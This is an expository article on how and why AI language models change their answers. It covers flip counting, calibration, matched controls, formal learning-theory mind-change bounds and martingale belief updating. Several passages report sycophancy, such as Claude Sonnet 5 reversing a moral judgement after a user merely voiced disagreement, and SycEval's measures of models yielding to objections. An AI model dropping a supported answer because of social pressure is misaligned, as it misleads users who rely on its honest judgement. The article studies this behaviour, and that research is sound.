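# Mind changes and retractions in learned AI systems and the cost of revising outputs

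## What counts as changing an answer

In the study of learning systems, a mind change is a switch from one answer to another when a system answers the same question more than once. The idea comes from formal learning theory, a field between philosophy and computer science that studies when a learner can reach the truth from a stream of data and how often it must revise its conjecture on the way. Much current interest concerns large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. Their answers change when new information arrives, when they reason for longer, when a user objects, when a developer replaces one version with another, and sometimes when nothing relevant has happened.

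In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 whether it was morally wrong or acceptable for a person to pour water on someone's open wound to remove bacteria. The model answered "acceptable", then later in the same conversation answered "wrong". Those two answers alone could have several explanations. Models' outputs are partly random, so the second answer might be due to chance. The model might have been almost evenly split between the two answers, so that almost any change in the conversation would switch its answer. Or the user might have added that the water came from a ditch, which would make the second answer an improvement.

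### Counting changes in a sequence of answers

Fix a question and write the successive answers as A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ. The number of mind changes is the number of neighbouring pairs that differ:

mind changes = Σ [Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁], for i from 0 to n − 1,

where the bracket is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. Learning theorists count changes of hypothesis this way, for instance in *Teachers, Learners and Oracles* (2015). Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, apply the same formula to the answers a model gives when they interrupt its reasoning after each sentence.

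Suppose a system's answers to a multiple-choice question run C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D. This sequence contains three mind changes, from C to B, from B back to C, and from C to D. The return to C is a reversal, meaning a change to the opposite answer or to one given up before. The switch to B is also a transient flip, a change that the system undoes within a few steps (Datta and colleagues allow up to three). The number of mind changes depends on how long an answer must last to count. If a new answer must hold for two steps in a row, B doesn't count and the sequence contains only one mind change, from C to D.

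A retraction is the withdrawal of an earlier answer, with or without a replacement. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, define it more narrowly as the model immediately acknowledging that its answer was wrong, whether or not a correct one follows. For example, a model asked for a politician born in New York City might name Hillary Clinton and then add that she was born in Chicago. That is a retraction, but it becomes a mind change only if the model then names someone else. Two separate conversations can also produce different answers without a retraction in either.

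These counts don't require knowing the right answer, but counting positive flips (wrong to correct) and negative flips (correct to wrong) does. If D is correct, the sequence above has one positive flip and two changes between wrong answers, which are neither. If C is correct, the same sequence has two negative flips and one positive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* draws the same distinction, calling changes from true to false "regressive" and changes from false to true "progressive", with a third class for changes from false to false.

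A flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer changes under a stated condition, so it depends on which cases are in the denominator. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which compares an old classifier with its replacement, divides negative flips (inputs the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) by all test inputs. If the old version got 900 of 1,000 inputs right and the new one gets 27 of those 900 wrong, the negative flip rate is 2.7%. Dividing by the 900 instead would give 3%.

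### The answer and the probability behind it

A system that says "yes" whenever it puts the probability of yes above one half will change its answer if that probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49. It will keep its answer if the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55, although that shift is twenty times as large and lowers the odds from 19:1 to about 11:9. A count of mind changes therefore omits the shift that would matter far more to anyone who had bet on the answer.

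A language model may not have any such probability behind its answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether it helps to assume one. For each of 500 cases in three domains (kidney-disease screening, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments), they asked models 16 different questions about one unknown fact, some requiring a probability and others a decision or a response to a bet. They then fitted a single hidden number per case and used it to predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Those models also came close to following the threshold rule just described, while weaker ones followed the hidden number only loosely. Smolin and Wilder do not claim to settle whether models really have beliefs, but a hidden number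 that predicts a model's answers is enough for counting changes of answer.

In practice, researchers usually estimate the probability more simply. They can ask the model for it, and in Smolin and Wilder's best models that one reply had over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of replies. But stated probabilities vary with the phrasing of the question, so *Latent Coherence* (2026) used three wordings for some questions to separate this variation from persistent errors. Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 50 to 100 answers per question and treated each option's share as its probability. This measures how the model's answers are distributed, which may differ from its stated confidence.

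### Why a model can answer differently without learning anything

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything in its context window, including the question, any documents, and the conversation so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute those probabilities, are set during training and normally stay fixed during a conversation.

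Chance enters when the software picks a token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours likely tokens. If "acceptable" has probability 0.6 and "wrong" 0.4 at temperature 1, the split becomes roughly 0.69 to 0.31 at temperature 0.5 and 0.88 to 0.12 at 0.2. At zero, the software always picks the likelier token. Above zero, two runs on identical text can differ. If an answer has probability p and its only rival has probability 1 − p, two independent draws disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 9.5% at p = 0.95 and 49.5% at p = 0.55. Repeated answers therefore show a large loss of confidence that a single answer can hide.

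Small early differences can also grow. When a model reasons in writing before answering, each sentence it samples becomes part of the input for what follows. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities was associated with which piece of reasoning came before them.

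This kind of randomness adds no knowledge. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection* (2026) notes that sampling only exposes the uncertainty already in the model. New text in the context window, however, can carry evidence, and the model can respond to it without any change to its weights. The model can respond just as readily to an irrelevant change of wording.

### Calibration

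A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% should be right. One measure is the calibration gap, the mean stated confidence minus the share of correct answers, which is positive for an overconfident system. Another is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions, and five scored worse than a guesser who picks at random and always states 25% confidence.

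A model's calibration on one task is a poor guide to its calibration on another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by only 0.1 percentage points at spotting AI-generated portraits, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). In the question-answering audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the same model stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave its Ultra version 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its mean stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its estimates were still somewhat informative, since a conjecture it solved had a higher stated chance than one it failed to solve about 71% of the time.

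Calibration can also be used to judge how often a system should disagree with itself. If it samples its answers from calibrated probabilities, two draws should disagree as often as one draw is wrong. For example, if a system gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, two draws disagree 42% of the time. If those probabilities are calibrated, the first answer is correct on 70% of similar questions and the second on 30%, so a draw is also wrong 42% of the time. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) explains this equality for groups of separately trained classifiers, and the same arithmetic applies to repeated draws from one system. A system that always gave its likelier answer would never contradict itself on these questions, but it would still be wrong 30% of the time.

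### Why a flip rate needs a matched control

Suppose that 12% of a model's answers change after a user objects, and 8% change when the researcher repeats the test with the objection deleted and everything else left in place. This second test is a matched control, and the effect of the objection is the difference between the two rates, 4 percentage points. About two thirds of the changes seen after an objection would have happened without it.

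The 4-point difference is a net figure, so it doesn't show which 40 answers the objection changed. An objection that made some answers change and kept others from changing could produce the same difference. With 1,000 independent trials in each condition, the 95% interval is about 1.4 to 6.6 points. With only 100, it widens to about −4 to 12, so the objection might have had no effect.

Huang and Zhang base their whole method on this subtraction. They replay a conversation with and without one line from the user, keep every other byte identical, and average the difference over questions. The baseline can be large. On their hardest arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers when the user raised no objection.

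The same logic applies when comparing two kinds of objection. SycEval, a test of how readily models give way to users, found more yielding to objections made before the model's answer than to those made after it. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that in SycEval's milder versions, only the early objections named a rival answer. When both kinds named one, models yielded more to the late objections in three of the five setups they tested. They also warn against relying on the most likely reply. If a model gives way in 20% of draws, its most likely reply is still to hold firm, so a test at temperature zero would show no yielding.

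The control mostly settles the question for the wound example. All 21 of Claude Sonnet 5's preliminary answers were "acceptable", and so was its answer in the control. It switched when the user added one sentence claiming to be fairly confident that the act was wrong. The user didn't mention a ditch or any other new fact. The switch could still be chance, because 21 matching answers cannot rule out a minority answer with a probability of up to about 13%, but they don't fit a near-even judgement.

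### Three readings of frequent reversals

On the **instability** reading, answers change for reasons unrelated to the question. Changes should then occur without new input, depend on irrelevant details of wording, and appear even when the model states high confidence. Taking the majority answer over many runs should help. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits models' errors into a consistent part (bias) and a scattered part (variance), using at least 30 samples per question in most tests. Variance made up a larger share of the errors as models reasoned for longer, and Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently in nearly every sample. Varied answers alone don't establish instability, though, because a calibrated system that samples its answers to hard questions will also give varied answers.

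**Uncertainty near a boundary.** A model may reverse its answer because its judgement is nearly even, so the reversal reflects real uncertainty. Such reversals should cluster on boundary items, questions on which the model's repeated answers split almost evenly, and its stated probabilities should be near one half. There is decent evidence for the clustering. Guo and colleagues offered seven models a new wrong option after their first answer. On economics questions, the models switched to it 10% of the time when their earlier samples had been unanimous and 38% when they had not. That study had no matched control, but Huang and Zhang subtract one and also find much larger effects near the boundary. Closeness to the boundary can't explain everything, though, because in the three models that a user's contrary opinion moved most, questions with unanimous samples still supplied about half of the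 total effect.

**Sound updating.** If a model reverses its answers in response to evidence, the reversals should disappear in a control that removes the evidence and become more common when the evidence is stronger. Their direction should not be predictable in advance, a constraint on rational belief change called the martingale property. Over many questions, positive flips should outnumber negative ones, though any single flip may be negative. Suppose a model assigns its answer a probability of 0.6, and a test that is right nine times in ten then points to the only alternative. The odds move from 6 to 4 in favour of the first answer to 6 to 1 against it, so switching is a warranted update, meaning that the evidence available at the time justifies it. The switch will still replace a correct answer with a wrong one in one such case out of seven.

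## How many mind changes learning can require

Even a learner that revises only on good evidence may have to change its answer many times before getting it right. Formal learning theory studies how many changes a problem can force on every learner that eventually succeeds.

### Learning in the limit

Hilary Putnam (1965) and E. Mark Gold (1967) studied programs that may change their answer finitely many times, as long as they end on the right one. Alan Turing proved that if the first answer is final, no program can correctly determine for every computer program whether it will ever stop running. If one mind change is allowed, a program can do this by answering "no", running the given program, and switching to "yes" if that program stops.

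Gold applied the idea to languages, treated as sets of strings. The learner sees the members of an unknown set one at a time, in any order, and conjectures a description of the set after each. It gets no information about what lies outside the set. It succeeds if it eventually stops changing its conjecture and the final one is correct. Kötzing and Palenta (2014), in *A Map of Update Constraints in Inductive Inference*, give the example of a learner that conjectures "the multiples of 4" until it sees an even number not divisible by 4, then changes to "the multiples of 2". Learning one known set is trivial because the learner can always name that set, so the interesting question is which classes of sets a single learner can handle, whichever member is the target.

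A learner can succeed without knowing that it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an ornithologist who says "all ravens are black" until a raven of another colour turns up. This method always settles on the right answer after at most one change of mind, but if all ravens are black, the ornithologist can never be certain of it. A sceptic who refuses to generalise makes no mistakes, but never answers the question if all ravens are black.

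Similar guarantees exist for noisy data. *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Leshem, 2026) builds on a procedure that estimates an unknown average from repeated measurements. If the average is a fraction, the procedure settles on the right one with probability 1 after finitely many wrong answers, but it gives no limit on how long this will take.

### Mind-change bounds

A learner has a mind-change bound of n on a class of sets if it changes its conjecture at most n times, for any target set in the class and any order of the data. For example, if the target is a set of at most n numbers, a learner can conjecture exactly the numbers it has seen so far. It starts with the empty set and changes its conjecture only when a new number appears, so it makes at most n changes.

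No successful learner can guarantee fewer. An opponent who chooses the data can proceed as follows:

1. Show nothing until the learner conjectures the empty set. It must do so eventually, because the empty set is a possible target.
2. Show the number 1, and repeat it until the learner conjectures {1}, which it must do for the same reason.
3. Add the number 2, wait for {1, 2}, and continue in this way up to n numbers.

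Each new number forces the learner to change its mind at least once. *Teachers, Learners and Oracles* uses the same construction for any rising chain of sets, each contained in the next.

If the class contains every finite set, no fixed number of mind changes is enough for all targets, although the learner needs only finitely many for each one. The opponent can exceed any bound n by building up to a set of n + 1 numbers. Gold showed that adding one more target, the set of all natural numbers, makes the class unlearnable. The opponent can then keep adding numbers forever, and the learner never stops changing its conjecture, even though the data come from a set in the class.

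Some problems without a fixed bound still have a weaker limit, which theorists express with ordinals, numbers that continue the counting sequence past the finite ones. The learner keeps a counter that must go down at every mind change. If the counter starts at ω, the first infinite ordinal, the learner must replace it with a finite number of its choice at the first change, and that number limits the remaining changes. Suppose the target consists of all natural numbers from some unknown k upwards. No fixed bound works, because the data may start with a huge number and come down one step at a time. But if the first number is 40, k is at most 40, and 40 further changes are enough. A counter that starts at ω·2 lets the learner set a finite limit and replace it once. No ordinal works for the class of all finite sets, because an opponent who chooses the data could keep forcing mind changes, and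 a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever.

### Leaving a correct answer and returning to it

In U-shaped learning, a learner leaves a correct conjecture for a wrong one and later returns to the correct one. Children do this when they say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. This looks like a defect, so theorists have asked what a learner loses if it must avoid the pattern.

Kötzing and Palenta report that, under Gold's criterion, any class some learner can learn is also learnable without ever abandoning a correct conjecture. Two stricter rules do reduce what is learnable. Decisive learning forbids returning to any abandoned conjecture, right or wrong, and conservative learning forbids changing a conjecture that still fits the data. If the learner sees only which examples have arrived, without their order or number, neither rule further reduces what it can learn.

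The way to avoid U-shapes is rather artificial. A conjecture in this theory is a program that lists a set. The proof replaces it with a program that lists the same set unless it finds further data from that set that would make the learner change its mind, in which case it lists something else. Any conjecture that the learner might have abandoned while it was correct therefore becomes incorrect, and the U-shape disappears.

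This trick needs a large supply of possible conjectures, which a question with a fixed set of answers doesn't provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two hypotheses about swans, that all but finitely many are white and that all but finitely many are black. Suppose an opponent shows white swans until the learner answers "white", then black swans until it answers "black", then white swans forever. A learner that always ends up right must return to "white", the correct answer it had abandoned. The example also shows why a learner can go wrong by keeping an answer until something contradicts it. No finite number of swans contradicts either hypothesis, so such a learner would keep its first answer even if it were wrong.

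### Why the simplest theory minimises retractions

The philosopher Kevin Kelly uses mind changes to defend Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler theories. *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification* (Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, 2012) summarises the argument. Suppose competing theories differ in how many effects they imply, and an effect may be so subtle that it appears very late or only in a very large sample. The simplest theory consistent with the data is then the one that implies no effects beyond those already seen.

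Compare a learner that always conjectures the number of effects seen so far with a rival that jumps from "one" to "three" when the second effect appears. The opponent can punish the jump:

1. It withholds further effects. The truth might be "two", so the rival must eventually retract "three" or risk being wrong forever.
2. Once the rival says "two", the opponent reveals a third effect, and the rival has to return to "three".
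3. The opponent can then reveal more effects, each of which forces another change on both learners.

If there are three effects in total, the simplest-first learner answers 0, 1, 2, 3 and changes its mind three times. The rival answers 0, 1, 3, 2, 3 and changes its mind four times, including a U-shape (3, 2, 3). Later effects don't remove the extra change. But if the third effect had appeared promptly, the rival would have answered 0, 1, 3 and changed its mind only twice. Preferring simplicity therefore gives a better guarantee, although a lucky guess can lead to fewer mind changes in a particular case.

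A Bayesian might object that the worst case deserves little weight because long delays followed by a surprise are improbable. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson answer that a prior probability favouring simple theories assumes what the argument was meant to establish. They add that Bayesian methods are subject to the same forced reversals if they converge to the truth. Other researchers rule out the reversals by making stronger assumptions, which Kelly and Mayo-Wilson consider unrealistic. Some methods can identify certain causal structures without risking a retraction by giving no answer until the data clearly depart from the difficult cases.

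I find a different objection harder to dismiss, namely that the count depends on what qualifies as an effect.

Nelson Goodman's word "grue" applies to things that are green if examined before a certain time and blue otherwise. A learner that says "all emeralds are green" until it sees a blue one changes its mind at most once. This result depends on which sequences of observations are possible, and for some sets of possible sequences the same reasoning favours "grue". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the result doesn't depend on whether "green" or "grue" is the basic word in the learner's language.

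The argument also gives no reason to think that the simplest theory is true. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson accept this, because no method is reliable at a given sample size in the problems they study. The argument does give a reason to prefer fewer retractions, but the strength of that reason depends on how much each retraction matters.

### Retractions in chance

Statistical methods work from random samples, so their answers can change through noise alone. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson therefore count how far the probability of each answer falls as the sample grows. For a method M and a true distribution p, the total is

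r(M, p) = Σₙ Σ_T max(0, pₙ₋₁(M = T) − pₙ(M = T)),

where pₙ(M = T) is the chance that M gives answer T on a sample of size n, and the sums run over all sample sizes and all answers. If every chance is 0 or 1, each mind change adds exactly 1, and the formula gives the ordinary count.

The forcing argument carries over to any consistent method, meaning one whose chance of giving the right answer approaches 1 as the sample grows. Take the question of whether an average is exactly zero:

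1. If the average is zero, the method says "zero" with a chance near 1 at some sample size.
2. An average very slightly different from zero produces almost the same samples at that size, so the method still says "zero" with a chance near 1.
3. Consistency then requires it to say "not zero" with a chance near 1 at some larger size.

For instance, suppose the true average is 0.01, the standard deviation is 1, and the method outputs "not zero" when the sample average is further from zero than √(ln n / n). Its chance of outputting "zero" is about 98% with 10,000 normally distributed observations, 59% with 100,000, and almost nil with a million. That fall adds about 0.98 to the total. If k + 1 theories form a chain in which each is almost indistinguishable from some version of the next, the steps repeat, and the worst-case total is at least k.

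Kelly and Mayo-Wilson apply this to inferring causes from observational data. They prove that, for two standard families of causal models, a consistent method can be made to switch between "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" any number of times, as long as enough further variables might turn out to matter. They also tested four published algorithms in simulations where X did cause Y, with 100 trials at each sample size. Two algorithms, CPC and GES, came close to the unavoidable total of two retractions. A third, PC, saved time by inferring the results of some statistical tests from others. At around 10,000 observations, this shortcut led it to answer "X causes Y" in about a third of trials, although the data fitted the opposite answer equally well. The chance of that answer then fell again, which added to PC's total of retractions even though the answer was correct.

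A low total of retractions in chance doesn't guarantee steady answers, though. A method that chose between two answers by tossing a fair coin at every sample size would have no retractions in chance, because its probability of giving each answer would never change, yet its answer would change half the time. Consistency rules out such behaviour only in the long run.

### Generating language without identifying it

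A language model can produce valid text without identifying the exact language it comes from. In language generation in the limit, a framework that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024, the learner sees members of an unknown infinite set and only has to produce new ones. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) explain in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that a learner can generate successfully for every countable collection of languages, but can identify the target language for very few collections.

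A successful generator may still change its output forever. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) considers a collection containing the set of all natural numbers and every set that lacks exactly one of them. Suppose a generator always outputs the set of all numbers except the smallest one it has not yet seen. If the target lacks only 7, all the numbers below 7 eventually appear, and the generator settles on the right set. If the target is the set of all numbers, the smallest unseen number keeps rising and the output set keeps changing, even though every version of it is valid.

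Stable generation requires the output set to eventually stop changing, which no generator can guarantee on this collection. Whenever the output set includes an unseen number, the opponent can list every other number until the generator drops the unseen one, then reveal it and repeat the process with another. Removing the set of all numbers from the collection makes stable generation possible. The generator still can never certify that its output is valid, because any finite amount of data leaves infinitely many candidates for the missing number.

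Mansouri and colleagues also characterise exactly when stable generation is possible. Each language needs a finite set of telltale examples. Languages with the same telltale set must have infinitely many strings in common, and two languages may contain each other's telltale sets only if those sets are identical. Once the target's telltale examples have appeared, the generator can output the shared strings without changing its output again. If the generator can also check in each round whether a string of its choice belongs to the target, requiring stability no longer limits what can be generated.

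Requiring stability is more restrictive when the generator must also cover nearly all of the target. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, prove that a stable generator can cover all but finitely many of the target's strings only on collections where it could also identify the target. Without the stability requirement, such coverage is possible on some additional collections.

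Li and Zhang (2026), in *GenLimitLib*, bound the number of output changes when the data may include the generator's own earlier output, as can happen when developers train models on text from the web. The generator must choose its output from a list of N sets. Success is impossible for some lists, including one with only three sets, but for any other list some generator succeeds with at most N changes. This generator ignores any observation that its first proposal could have produced and uses the rest to eliminate candidates. Apart from one possible change at the start, it changes its output only when it eliminates a candidate, which can happen at most N − 1 times.

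The number of wrong outputs is a separate matter. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, show that for N candidate languages, a generator can limit its mistakes to log₂ N, rounded down, which is nine for 1,000 languages. It gives each language a weight and outputs the unseen string for which the languages containing it have the greatest total weight. Each mistake doubles the true language's weight, but the total weight of all the languages never grows, which limits the number of mistakes. For infinite collections, making fewer mistakes can mean making the last one later. In one family that Li and Zhang analyse, with blocks of ten strings, a generator facing the fifth language can guarantee either at most one mistake, with all outputs valid after 51 observations, or at most four, with all outputs valid after 41.

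### Applying the bounds to a deployed model

A lower bound on mind changes means that every successful learner must make at least that many changes on some sequence of data. The bound alone doesn't show that the data a particular model received forced its changes. To show that, one would have to list the possible answers and identify what in the data ruled each one out. This is sometimes feasible. If a user supplies two relevant facts, each of which calls for at most one change, and the model changes its answer five times, at least three of the changes need another explanation. Random sampling is one possible explanation, but most of these theorems exclude it because they assume that the data determine the learner's answer.

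A finite record also cannot establish whether a system will converge. A learner may change its answer a thousand times before settling, or keep the same answer for a thousand steps and then change it. Kalavasis and colleagues likewise note that no finite run can confirm that a generator is stable.

The theorems also assume that the truth is among the possibilities considered and that informative data keep arriving, but a model may have no way to represent the right answer, and a conversation may end after three messages. Similar gaps have long complicated attempts to apply Gold's work to children learning to speak, and Johnson (2004) notes that views differ about what Gold's theorem shows. The lower bounds apply only to learners that succeed on every target, so they don't cover a model that never changes its answer and therefore fails on some targets.

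## How far a rational reasoner's beliefs should move

Mind-change bounds apply to reasoners that give definite answers, and they assume worst-case data. If a reasoner gives probabilities instead, Bayes' rule limits how far they should move on average.

### Why the next change must be unpredictable

Let p be a reasoner's probability for a hypothesis H, and suppose it is about to observe one of several possible signals. After signal s, Bayes' rule gives

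P(H | s) = P(s | H) p / P(s).

To find the belief the reasoner should expect to hold afterwards, weight each possible new belief by the probability of its signal:

Σₛ P(s) P(H | s) = Σₛ P(s | H) p = p.

The last step works because the probabilities of all the signals, given H, add up to 1. The expected future belief therefore equals the present belief, which is called the martingale property. A reasoner that expected its belief to rise would already have a reason to raise it.

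A rational reasoner can sometimes predict the size of the next change in their belief. Someone waiting for the result of a decisive medical test knows that their belief is about to move a long way. They can also sometimes predict which direction is more likely. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) describe a politician who will win an election if they avoid a gaffe every remaining day, and lose otherwise. If the chance of a gaffe is 10% a day and five days remain, the chance of winning is 59%. A day without a gaffe raises it to about 66%, and a gaffe lowers it to zero. The rise is nine times as likely as the fall, but the fall is nine times as large, so the average change is zero.

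A rational reasoner can expect to change its answer. Suppose it assigns "yes" a probability of 0.6, and tomorrow's evidence has a 78% chance of lowering that to 0.49 and a 22% chance of raising it to 1. The average is still 0.6, so "yes" is the better answer today even though the reasoner will probably say "no" tomorrow.

A calibrated reasoner can change its mind much less often about confident answers. Suppose it starts out 95% confident in each answer, so 5% of its answers are wrong. Among the answers where its belief later falls to one half or lower, at least half are wrong. Its belief can therefore fall that far on at most 10% of questions, however much evidence arrives. For a starting belief of p, the limit is 2(1 − p). A model that states 95% confidence and later abandons 30% of those answers was either overconfident at the start or updated badly.

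An observer may not be able to tell from the data alone whether predictable changes in belief come from faulty updating or inaccurate starting beliefs. A Bayesian reasoner's expected change in belief is zero under its own probabilities, but an outside observer will see an average change of zero only if the starting beliefs also match the real frequencies. If they don't, the reasoner's beliefs can move in a predictable direction even when it follows Bayes' rule perfectly.

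### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin use the martingale property to work out how much movement to expect. They define belief movement as the sum of squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty at a belief π is π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at one half and zero at certainty. Over any period and for any kind of signal, a Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For a single step from π to π′,

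(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′).

The left side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. It averages to zero because the reasoner already knows the factor 2π − 1 on the right, and the expected value of the other factor, π − π′, is zero.

Suppose a belief starts at 0.5, moves to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, and then becomes certain when the answer is revealed. The first squared change is 0.3² = 0.09. From 0.8, the belief goes to 1 with probability 0.8 and to 0 with probability 0.2, so the expected squared change is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. By symmetry, it is also 0.16 from 0.2. The expected total movement is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, which equals the initial uncertainty. On any one question, the total is 0.13 if the first move was toward the correct answer and 0.73 if it was away from it.

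Any other sequence of signals that starts at 0.5 and ends in certainty gives the same average. If a reasoner's beliefs move more than this on average over many questions, they return towards one half too often. Augenblick and Rabin show that overreacting to signals and neglecting prior information both cause too much movement, while underreaction and strong confirmation bias cause too little. The comparison cannot detect errors in steps that start from exactly 0.5, where 2π − 1 is zero, so it would miss a reasoner that always jumped from 0.5 to 0.75, even though this violates the martingale property.

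A single sequence of beliefs can sometimes be enough to reject rational updating. If a rational reasoner's belief starts at 0.5 and ends in certainty, its movement exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin also prove a tighter limit of about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true limit is near 1.31. A belief that went from 0.5 to 0.9 and then swung between 0.9 and 0.1 four times would exceed all three limits, with a movement of 0.16 + 4 × 0.64 = 2.72. Too little movement on one question is never suspicious in the same way. If the politician has an even chance of getting through 100 days without a gaffe, half the time the belief climbs from 0.5 to 1 in tiny steps, with a total movement below 0.003.

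Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved about 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, so the excess movement looks like a personal trait. In a large sports-betting market, prices moved about as much as uncertainty fell once Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

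### Large swings are limited, small crossings are not

Doob's upcrossing inequality limits how often, on average, a rational belief can make a large swing. *Almost Sure Martingale Convergence Theorem* (Wu, 2015) gives a short proof, which is easiest to follow as a trading example. A ticket pays 1 if the hypothesis is true and always sells at the reasoner's current probability. A trader buys one ticket when the price is 0.4 or lower, sells it once the price reaches 0.6, and then repeats the process. Each completed rise earns at least 0.2. No strategy makes money on average at fair prices, so losses must offset these gains on average. The trader can lose money only on a ticket still held at the end, and can lose no more than the 0.4 paid for it. The expected number of rises from 0.4 to 0.6 is therefore at most 0.4 / 0.2 = 2.

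The limit holds for any starting belief and any amount of evidence. For a belief that starts at 0.5, it falls to one, because the loss on the last ticket is at most 0.4 times the final probability that the hypothesis is false, and that probability averages 0.5. A belief at 0.4 has at most a two-thirds chance of reaching 0.6, and the same bound applies to falling back from 0.6 to 0.4, so each further round trip has a chance of at most 4/9. Starting from 0.5, five or more rises from 0.4 to 0.6 should occur on no more than about 2% of questions.

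Crossings of a single threshold have no such limit. Suppose a calibrated reasoner says "yes" only when its probability is above 0.5. Its probability starts at 0.5 and moves up or down by 0.01 at each step, with equal chances, until it reaches 0 or 1. On average, it changes its answer about 50 times. With steps of 0.001, the average is about 500, and it keeps growing as the steps shrink. Expected movement is 0.25 in every case, because squaring the steps makes small ones add very little.

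A rational reasoner can therefore change its mind many times while its belief stays close to the threshold, but repeated swings between 0.4 and 0.6 are much harder to reconcile with rational updating.

### The evidence behind an estimate

Two reasoners can both expect heads with probability 0.5 and be right to revise that estimate by different amounts after seeing the same tosses. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about an unknown rate with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose mean is a/(a + b). Each head adds 1 to a, and each tail adds 1 to b. Beta(1,1) treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and updating it on 49 heads and 49 tails gives Beta(50,50). Ten heads in a row move the Beta(1,1) estimate from 0.5 to 0.92, but the Beta(50,50) estimate only from 0.5 to 0.55.

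Augenblick and Rabin's result also applies to such estimates, with variance as the measure of uncertainty. The variance is about 0.083 for Beta(1,1) and 0.0025 for Beta(50,50), so given unlimited tosses, the Beta(1,1) estimate should move about 34 times as much. A large revision may simply mean that the first answer rested on little evidence.

In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues tested whether language models keep track of this weight of evidence. They described 64 past coin tosses to nine open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, either as a full list or as a summary of the counts. They then added 16 new tosses and used the change in each model's estimate to calculate how many new tosses would carry as much weight as the old belief. For a Bayesian, the answer is 64 in both formats. Across the nine models, it ranged from 20 to 53 for the list and from 9 to 151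 for the summary. The largest models, with up to 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

The difference remained in most models when the starting estimates were nearly the same. For six of the models, Li and colleagues picked lists and summaries that had led to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In four models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the list. In a fifth, Qwen3.8-27B, the list-based estimate moved 2.5 times as far. The sixth model treated the two formats alike, but this changed when the question was worded differently.

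Li and colleagues propose that these models estimate the weight of the evidence afresh from the text each time, rather than storing a count. This fits well with what happened when three of the models reasoned in writing before answering. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones, and then gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were listed or summarized. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total. Among the proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both formats a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

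The experiment covers only coin tosses, where the right weight is known exactly. It still suggests a risk for systems that replace a long conversation with a summary to save space. The summary may preserve the model's current answer but make the model too quick or too slow to revise it.

### Entrenchment during reasoning

The martingale property allows researchers to test a model's updating without knowing the right answers. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable changes in models' beliefs as they reasoned. A separate model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning step by step and gave a probability for the view expressed at each point. He and colleagues then fitted a straight line,

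change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × belief before the change,

and used the slope β₁ as the Martingale Score. It should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means that the higher a belief already is, the more it tends to rise, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a belief of 0.8 moves upwards by 0.06 more per reasoning step than a belief of 0.2.

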